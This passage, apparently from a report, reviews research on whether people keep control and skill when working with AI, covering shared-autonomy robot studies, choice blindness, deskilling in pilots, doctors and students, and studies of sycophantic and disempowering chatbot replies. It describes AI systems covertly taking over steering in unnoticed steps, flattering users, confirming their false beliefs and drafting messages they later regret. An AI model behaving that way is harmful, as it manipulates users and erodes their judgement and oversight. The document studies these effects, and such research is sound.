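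Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people about time instead of control. When people cause something to happen, they tend to underestimate the time between their action and its effect, which is called intentional binding. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later. People judged the press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when each occurred alone, so a gap of 250 milliseconds felt like about 190. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the movement and the tone seemed further apart instead.

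Binding is hard to fake, because participants don't know which answer would make them look in control. But psychologists dispute what it measures. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) found that the gap also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the key and people only watched. At least some of the effect therefore seems to come from people believing that one event caused another, whether or not they acted themselves. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) found that people who showed more binding did not rate their control any higher.

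### Three experiments with machines

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The software blended the person's direction with the robot's:

movement = α × robot's direction + (1 − α) × person's direction.

At α = 0 the person did all the steering. At α = 1 the joystick still started and stopped the arm and set its speed, but had no effect on where it went. The robot always headed straight for its goal, so with more help the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control. Across 120 attempts, longer paths went with more felt control (correlation 0.52).

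That correlation doesn't show that doing well makes people feel less in control, because the researchers changed α, which affected both the path and how much control people felt.

Collier and colleagues also tested whether people noticed how much help they were getting. Participants made two attempts in a row and said which had involved more help. When α differed by 0.2 or more, more of them answered correctly than not, but when it differed by 0.1, most thought the two were equal. So an AI partner that increased its share of the steering by a tenth at a time might gain full control without any single step being obvious. Participants compared only consecutive attempts, so we don't know whether they would notice the total change.

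When participants could set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5, they didn't adjust it during two thirds of the attempts. In a few of those, they had changed it before the start. They may have liked the setting, or they may have been too busy with the joystick to think about it.

A shared-control study in Munich seems to point the other way. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) had 22 people push a handle to one of three targets. A motor pushed towards the correct target, pushed towards a wrong one, or did nothing. Participants watched a cursor that followed the handle after a delay, and the researchers used their estimates of the delay to measure binding.

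**Contribution and felt control in the Munich study, from Endo and colleagues**

| What the motor did | Person's share of the force moving the handle | Felt control (0 to 1) | Average underestimate of the delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Pushed towards the correct target | 77.4% | 0.68 | 78 ms |
| Pushed towards a wrong target | 80.3% | 0.56 | 47 ms |

Endo and colleagues report that people felt more agency when the machine assisted them well, although they contributed less. This holds only in comparison with wrong guidance, and the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance (*p* < 0.07). People felt most in control with no help at all. The guidance also made no difference to how long they took, so the team's results were not improving.

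Ratings were highest without help, but binding was strongest with good help, so a researcher who used binding alone might have concluded that good help gives people more control than they have on their own. However, the overall effect of guidance on binding was not significant, and the expected pattern appeared at delays of 300 and 500 milliseconds but not at 700. The correlation between binding and ratings was −0.41 (people who felt more in control gave shorter estimates), so the two measures shared only about 17% of their variation.

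The third experiment appears to show that shared control does best on both counts. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 15 pairs of people used brain signals and eye movements to direct simulated kitchen robots to serve them a meal and a drink. In one mode, people drove the robots themselves. With shared control, they chose a place, the robot drove there, and then they chose what it should pick up or put down. With full automation, they chose only the meal and the drink.

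Pairs completed the task in 12 of 15 attempts with shared control (80%) and 10 of 15 with full automation (66.7%), a difference that was far from significant. People tended to feel more in control with shared control, but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.065). A separate set of questions about feeling helpless showed no effect of automation.

People also gave instructions differently in the two modes. With full automation, they chose by brain signals alone, and in tests the software told two such signals apart only 59% of the time. With shared control, an eye tracker first identified the object they wanted. Full automation may have felt less controllable because it sometimes got their choices wrong. People generally preferred it anyway because it was much less work.

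When people drove the robots themselves, they had the most to control but completed the task in only 2 of 15 attempts. They did not feel significantly more in control than in the other two modes.

### When good results feel like control

The comparator model is one explanation that fits all three experiments. In this model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and they feel less in control when the two don't match. How much of the work they did affects their feeling of control only if it affects the match.

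Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch as the angle between where the person steers and where the robot goes. Suppose someone pushes the joystick straight ahead while the robot's command points 60 degrees to the left. If the two commands are equally strong, the arm moves about 14 degrees away from the person's direction when the robot's share of control, α, is 0.25, 30 degrees at 0.5, 46 degrees at 0.75 and 60 degrees at 1. In the experiment, larger average angles were associated with feeling less in control. But if the person steers in the same direction as the robot's command, the angle is zero at every α, so the robot could take over the steering completely without the person seeing anything unusual.

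Participants with a joystick seldom steer in a straight line, so a robot that moves in one will often depart from their steering. In the Munich study, the helpful motor pushed people towards a target they were already heading for. In the kitchen study, misreading someone's choice of drink would have been obvious.

Good results may also make people feel in control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), Wen, Yamashita and Asama had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way. People did better and felt more in control than when the computer obeyed every press, even though many of their commands did nothing. They seem to have inferred from their success that they had caused it. Telling people about the help may not prevent this. Collier and colleagues cite an experiment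 by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which people credited themselves with an improvement that came from assistance, even when they knew about it.

The wording of the questions adds to the problem. In both the robot-arm study and the Munich study, researchers asked people whether the machine had moved just as they wanted and whether they felt they were causing the movement, then averaged the answers. If an AI partner does what people want before they act, they can truthfully answer yes to the first question even when the true answer to the second is no. Researchers would learn more by reporting the two answers separately.

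This makes felt control least reliable in the teams this question is about, where the AI performs well and its goals usually match the person's. Felt control would also detect some kinds of steering better than others. In the cooking game, a player whose AI partner blocks the onions notices a mismatch between intention and result every time they reach for one, but a player whose partner leaves a plate within reach just picks it up. Nobody seems to have asked players how much control they felt in each case, but the second player would probably report no loss.

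### Choices people did not make

People can even fail to notice that a choice was not theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected.

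People detected only about a quarter of these switches, even counting the ones they mentioned only afterwards. Those who missed a switch often explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness. When the researchers later described such a trick to people who had noticed nothing, most were sure they would have spotted it. So it's not much use asking doctors whether they would notice if their software started making decisions for them.

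Choosing between strangers' faces matters very little, and a doctor would be much more likely to notice if software swapped a diagnosis. But an AI partner can usually influence a decision without swapping anything, by offering a suggestion before the person has settled on a view. The person then has no earlier choice to compare it with.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Their writing and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards both moved towards the assistant's view, yet most of them thought its suggestions were balanced. Sharma and colleagues regard the effect on the writing as a distortion of people's actions.

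Looking for manipulative language wouldn't necessarily have helped people notice the AI's influence. In the public policy conversations in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the AI used tactics such as appeals to fear in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. It was about equally good at changing people's minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. People may have noticed these tactics and resisted, or the AI may have turned to them when it was already failing to persuade.

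Researchers can measure awareness by comparing what people report with what happened. The person in the 1,000-case example switched to the AI's answer in 295 cases. Suppose we later ask them, case by case, whether the AI changed their answer, and they say yes for 118 of the 295 and for 35 of the other 705. They noticed 40% of their switches and reported a switch in 5% of the cases where they made none. In total, they reported 153 switches, about half the true number.

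This calculation needs a record of first answers, and giving a first answer probably makes people more aware of changing it. Researchers can also vary the AI's suggestions at random, measure how far people's answers move on average, and compare that with how far people think their answers moved.

### Approving of influence without noticing it

Sharma and colleagues have the most evidence on whether people approve of influence they haven't noticed. They studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they went on to do.

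Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases, the AI tended to enthusiastically confirm something the user already suspected, such as that people were spying on them, and seldom made things up.

The rate also varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The overall rate is low partly because software development made up around 40% of Claude use.

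The evidence on approval comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values.

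The transcripts show the same contrast. In about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories and similar ideas with the AI's encouragement. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most went on believing. In about 50 others, users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, usually to partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once, making comments such as "It wasn't me."

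People seemed to notice when an AI misrepresented them but not when it misled them, partly because of how the researchers identified cases. They could recognise a false belief from what users did because of it, but they recognised an action that went against someone's values largely because the person said they regretted it. The count therefore leaves out users who never realised that a message they sent misrepresented them.

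The study also analyzes each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who had second thoughts the next day and didn't come back to say so. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. Their ratings apply to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The severity ratings are rough too. The AI came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

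Users' approval also affects other people, because developers use people's preferences to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected among them using a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Selecting replies this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. Training on preferences may therefore not make the problem worse, but developers can't rely on it to fix the problem.

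Those data are observational, so they can't show that the AI changed anyone's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

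Both groups talked to an AI, so some of the gap may exist because the blunter AI persuaded people that they were wrong. There is also no way to know who was right in the 800 private quarrels. But in a second experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts based on cases where most human judges had blamed the person asking for advice. Those who read flattering replies were again more convinced that this person was right, and they approved more of the AI even though it had moved them further from other people's judgement.

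An employer who surveys staff about their AI partner could easily misread high satisfaction, which might mean that the AI helps people think or that it agrees with them. The disclosure test can help tell these apart.

### Taking the blame

People who have lost control to an AI may still feel responsible for what it does. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 302 people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. They then read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending. They weren't told whether they or their partner had caused it.

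Participants rated their share of the responsibility from 0 (none of it mine) to 100 (all mine). Those with an AI partner gave themselves 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for those with a human partner. Three further studies, which brought the total to 1,801 people, found gaps of 9 to 14 points. The gap appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else.

This is surprising, since people usually like to shift blame and many distrust AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think it happens because people see an AI as less free to choose than a human. In their second study, this perception statistically accounted for about 44% of the gap. If they're right, it may also help explain why people overlook an AI's influence, since someone who thinks of the AI as a tool following instructions has little reason to wonder whether it is steering them. This last step is a guess that the studies did not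 test.

People can therefore feel, and be held, more responsible as their control shrinks. Suppose a bank replaces one of two loan officers with an AI that makes most of the decisions. The remaining officer's causal share may fall, yet both the officer and others may hold the officer more responsible when something goes wrong. The officer may also take feeling responsible as a sign of being in charge.

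In the fictional legal case described earlier, people held a human reviewer less responsible when the AI had a larger role. This result may differ from that of the bank scenarios because participants in the legal case knew what the AI had done, while the bank scenarios left that unstated. If so, a record of what the AI suggested and what the human changed would protect people from some undeserved blame.

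All four of the bank studies used imaginary loans, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Participants risked nothing by accepting blame, and real employees who could lose their jobs might be quicker to blame the software.

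## Can the human still do the task without the AI?

In a withdrawal test, researchers remove the AI and measure how well a person performs alone. For example, a loan officer who feels in charge of the bank's decisions can check that feeling by making some of them without the AI. A poor result may be a sign of deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with automation. It may also mean the person never had the ability or wasn't trying very hard.

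### Less practice for the human backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how operators in automated plants can lose the skill to run them by hand. Their job was to watch the controls and take over if something went wrong, but automation removed the practice they needed for taking over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary running because it happens when something unusual is going on.

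Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. One remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. If that seemed absurd, they would need to practice on simulators. The most successful automation might require the most spending on training, since its operators would get the least practice.

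Someone who takes over badly may still have the skill but have lost track of what the system is doing. Human-factors researchers call such operators "out of the loop". *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with 30 people in which operators found it harder to recover from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves, possibly because they had lost track of the situation. A withdrawal test should therefore give people time to take in the situation before scoring starts.

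*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had almost 18,000 hours of flying on average, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different systems and recorded the pilots' errors. They expected results like those of a 1971 study of pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but became much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

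**Errors by 16 airline pilots without the usual automation, from Casner and colleagues**

| Task | Errors |
|---|---:|
| Hold the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the assigned altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Set the final approach course from the chart | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
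| Keep to the assigned altitude when the altimeter lags | 12 of 16 pilots |

The pilots flew well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practised with all the automation off. They navigated much worse, and only one got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigational error. Nearly all of them could still tune and follow the radio beacons, but they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally monitors for them.

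When the researchers made instruments fail, the pilots almost always said aloud that something was wrong. But about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. After a fault in the airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigational errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along mentally while the automation works. That would be a simple remedy, but the correlation comes from only 16 people, and the pilots who navigate well may just be the ones who find navigation interesting.

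The study also has no baseline, because nobody tested these pilots before they began using automation or compared them with pilots who had never used it. But all of them said they had once practised beacon navigation a lot, and none said they still did, so forgetting is the most likely explanation. However, practice may not be enough for every skill. Pilots whose airlines trained them to deal with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar faults.

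### How a team can lose skill without losing points

Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example becomes less skilled but treats the AI's advice as before, accepting 95% of right advice and rejecting 20% of wrong advice when the two disagree. To keep the calculation simple, treat their errors as independent of the AI's. If the person alone is right with probability *h*, the team's accuracy is

0.9*h* + 0.95 × 0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.2 × 0.1*h* = 0.855 + 0.065*h*.

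The three terms on the left cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the person accepts its answer, and where only the person is right and keeps their own answer.

**Skill and team accuracy in the 1,000-case example, with independent errors (invented data)**

| The person | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has their original skill | 70% | 90.1% |
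| Has lost some of it | 60% | 89.4% |
| Is guessing | 50% | 88.8% |
| Is guessing, and always follows the AI | 50% | 90.0% |

(The team scored 89.9% in the original table because the human's errors overlapped slightly with the AI's.)

Each case has two possible answers, so someone who is right half the time does no better than chance. This person has lost all of their skill, but the team's accuracy has fallen by 1.3 percentage points. If they then follow the AI every time, the team regains nearly all of that accuracy.

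To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 90.1% to 88.8% at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need about 8,800 cases each from before and after the fall. Detecting the fall from 70% to 50% in unaided work would take only about 90 cases from each period.

The 0.065 in the formula is the chance that a right first answer affects the result. It equals 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1, because the person rejects 5% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. If they rejected 80% of wrong advice, the chance would be 0.125, and the same loss of skill would lower the team's score by 2.5 points. So the team score is least sensitive to lost skill when the person defers most, which is also when they get the least practice.

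The person in the example answers before seeing the AI's answer, so a record of first answers would show the decline. But most workplaces don't collect first answers, and people may not try as hard on them when they know help is coming, as may have happened in the kidney trial. An employer who measured skill by first answers might then mistake lower effort for deskilling.

### Losing a skill or never acquiring it

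Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates people whose ability in a field is largely formed from people who are still forming it. The same person can be in both positions, for example a senior programmer who starts using an unfamiliar library. Fan writes *K*₀ for someone's unaided ability before a period of AI use, *K*₁ for their unaided ability afterwards, and

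Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

for the change. An expert has lost skill if Δ*K* is negative. A trainee's Δ*K* can be positive even though the AI has held them back. Suppose a trainee starts at 50%, would have reached 70% without AI, and reaches 55% with it. A comparison of the trainee's own scores shows a gain of 5 points, while a comparison with similar trainees who learned without AI shows a shortfall of 15.

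A withdrawal test produces only a score, so what it means depends on the comparison.

**Ways to interpret a score without the AI**

| Design | Compares the score with | Can detect | Other explanations for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test alone | A standard for the job | Weak skills now | The person was never better |
| Before-and-after study | The same people's unaided work before they had AI | Lost skill | Different cases, workload or experience |
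| Randomised learning trial | People assigned at random to learn without AI | Skill never acquired | Unequal drop-out, or less effort on the test |

Casner and colleagues' study is of the first kind. The research on doctors mostly uses before-and-after comparisons, because hospitals can't easily keep a random half of their experienced staff from using a tool for years. Randomized trials give better evidence about cause, but they are usually short and involve people new to the task, so their results may not apply to experts who have used a tool for years.

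### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

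*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of deskilling and addiction, describes this result as a substantial reduction in doctors' ability and mentions that the colonoscopies were randomly assigned. But the random assignment only determined which examinations used AI once it was available. The fall comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

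The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, but the fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex. Other differences are harder to adjust for, because the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or, in more than a third of cases, the reason for the examination. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes in a summary of the criticism that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

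The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first. If the AI helped and the patients were alike, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues think that deskilling may have lowered the unaided rate and so made the AI look more useful than it was, both in their own data and in earlier trials. But the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall was not deskilling.

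Much of the fall also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall by themselves when researchers measure them again, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose that skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggested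 that doctors became less motivated and less focused. All of these would be bad for a patient examined without AI, but a doctor could probably reverse a change of habit much faster than a loss of skill.

A long enough withdrawal test could help distinguish a need to readjust from a loss of skill. Suppose two doctors' scores both fall from 70% to 60% on their first 20 cases without AI. If one is back at 70% by the hundredth case and the other is still at 60%, the first probably had to get used to examining cases unaided, while the second has lost something that practice doesn't quickly restore.

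Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to this. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

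**Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, from Pedersen and colleagues**

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. They seem to have kept about half of the improvement once the AI was removed, but their patients in that last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were more polyps to find. After adjustment, neither group's unaided results differed significantly from before to after the period with AI.

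This is better evidence than the Polish study, because the doctors had stopped using the AI altogether and the researchers planned the comparison in advance. But it doesn't rule out some deskilling. The confidence interval is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The AI also gave them no measurable help, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden a loss of skill from using the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using it.

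*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. Deskilling among doctors is therefore plausible but not established. Older software offers a clearer example. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Few people have used today's AI for that long.

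### Learning with an AI partner

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or without AI. They then took an exam without help.

**Scores compared with students who had no AI, from Bastani and colleagues' trial**

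| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guided tutor | +127% | No detectable difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have welcomed both tools. Students with the guided tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but no better in the exam, so their practice scores were a poor measure of what they had learned. Both tools ran on GPT-4, which suggests that the difference in exam results came from how each tool gave help. These students missed practice that would have taught them more mathematics, rather than losing mathematics they already knew.

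Adults can also do unfamiliar work with AI without learning how to do it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants 90-minute data-science tasks beyond their usual skills. One group had ChatGPT and training in how to use it, and the other had training in ordinary resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow. On a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. They did no better than the other group when they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT.

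Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger until they take it off. The consultants did not become worse at data science, because most of them couldn't do it to begin with. But they did become worse than the control group at judging which problems ChatGPT could solve, and they tended to overrate it. (The paper gives the number of participants as 573 in one place and 986 in another, and analyses work from 487. If people dropped out of the two groups for different reasons, the comparison is less reliable than random assignment would suggest.)

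In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior engineers wrote two features with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. It did not make them significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill developers need to check an AI's work.

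Developers' scores also varied with how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, where the trial took place, likewise found that those who learned more had used the assistant to build understanding. However, the developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or capable from the start.

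A similar study of 55 programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found that students scored higher on coding with AI (0.89, against 0.69 without) but lower on a quiz about what they had just done (0.41 against 0.53). Of the students without AI, 85% could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with it. Remembering a line doesn't show that a student could write one, but students who can't remember what is in their program will probably find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes.

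### How much of this is effort?

A person who has just lost their AI may do badly because they resent having to do the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure this by letting people skip problems. In their first experiment, people did 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

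That gap was partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet the second requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the group with it. In a second experiment, the researchers used easy problems to screen people before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

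A gap of 6 points after about 15 minutes is notable, but adults don't forget how to add fractions that quickly. The participants who had used the AI had missed the practice the others got, and their pay didn't depend on right answers, so some may have seen no reason to try.

**Unaided results by how people said they had used the AI, from Liu and colleagues' second experiment**

| Use of the AI | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
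|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Differences in motivation or skill could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so the gap doesn't prove that only answers do harm. The people who ignored the AI did 12 points better than people who never had it, and they can hardly have learned anything from an AI they didn't use. They were probably more motivated or better at fractions, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

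*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same limitation, because it did not assign people to reason more or less. People asked for more help when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. In a statistical model of their ability, their improvement depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked, which fits the other results.

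### Help that leaves people more skilled

Using AI can also improve how well people later work without it. Fan describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

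In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised writing empathetic responses, while the AI only assessed their responses and gave advice. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most of the qualities the researchers measured. An AI partner can therefore build skill if it comments on a person's attempt instead of replacing it. But leaving people to do all the thinking doesn't always work. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who got direct suggestions.

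Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who received AI-suggested replies during live chats. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. These outages served as unplanned withdrawal tests with real customers, a less artificial setting than a quiz. Seeing how customers reacted to each reply may have taught agents which ones to remember. But outages are short, and it is easier to learn to write good customer replies by imitation than to learn mathematics that way.

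Records of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform suggest the opposite. Fan reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could do for them. Their scores on supervised tests of what they had retained went down, while their unsupervised scores went up. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period may have contributed, but the pattern matches that of Bastani and colleagues' trial.

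Fan concludes that the effect of AI on unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that it consistently varies with whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Researchers assigned the kind of help people got in three of the trials, but none controlled how much thinking people actually did, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

### When a lost skill is lost agency

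Sharma and colleagues give steering by the stars as an example of a skill that people can lose without losing agency, since a sailor with GPS still decides where to go and gets there. Losing a skill that people need to judge what is happening and act on it would reduce their agency.

Casner and colleagues' pilots show that losing some skills reduces human control more than losing others. A pilot who is slow at navigating by radio beacon has lost little control over the flight, at least while the navigation computer works and the aircraft has a spare. A pilot who follows a faulty altimeter without checking the others is in a worse position, because pilots need to compare instruments to tell whether the automation is right.

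The 1,000-case example shows how a loss of skill can make a person's other powers useless. If the person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, the AI is wrong in 21% of the cases where they disagree and 4.5% of those where they agree, so a disagreement is a useful sign that the AI may be wrong. If the person is guessing, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases whether they agree or not, so disagreements don't help them find its errors.

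Their checks will probably catch fewer errors too. In the earlier example, a check takes 3 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, so checks that catch 75% of wrong answers save time only if the AI's error rate is above 6.7%. If the person now catches only 40%, that threshold rises to 3/(0.40 × 60) = 12.5%. The AI's error rate is 10% everywhere, so a sensible person would stop checking altogether. They could still override any answer, but without checking they would have no good reason to.

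Being able to act without the AI also matters, but how much depends on the job. It matters more for a pilot, who can't postpone a landing for long, than for a hospital, which can often postpone a colonoscopy if its software fails. People need some unaided skill to refuse the AI, too. An employee who objects to how an AI partner has been steering them can stop using it only if they can do the job without it, perhaps with a second AI that doesn't steer them in the same way.

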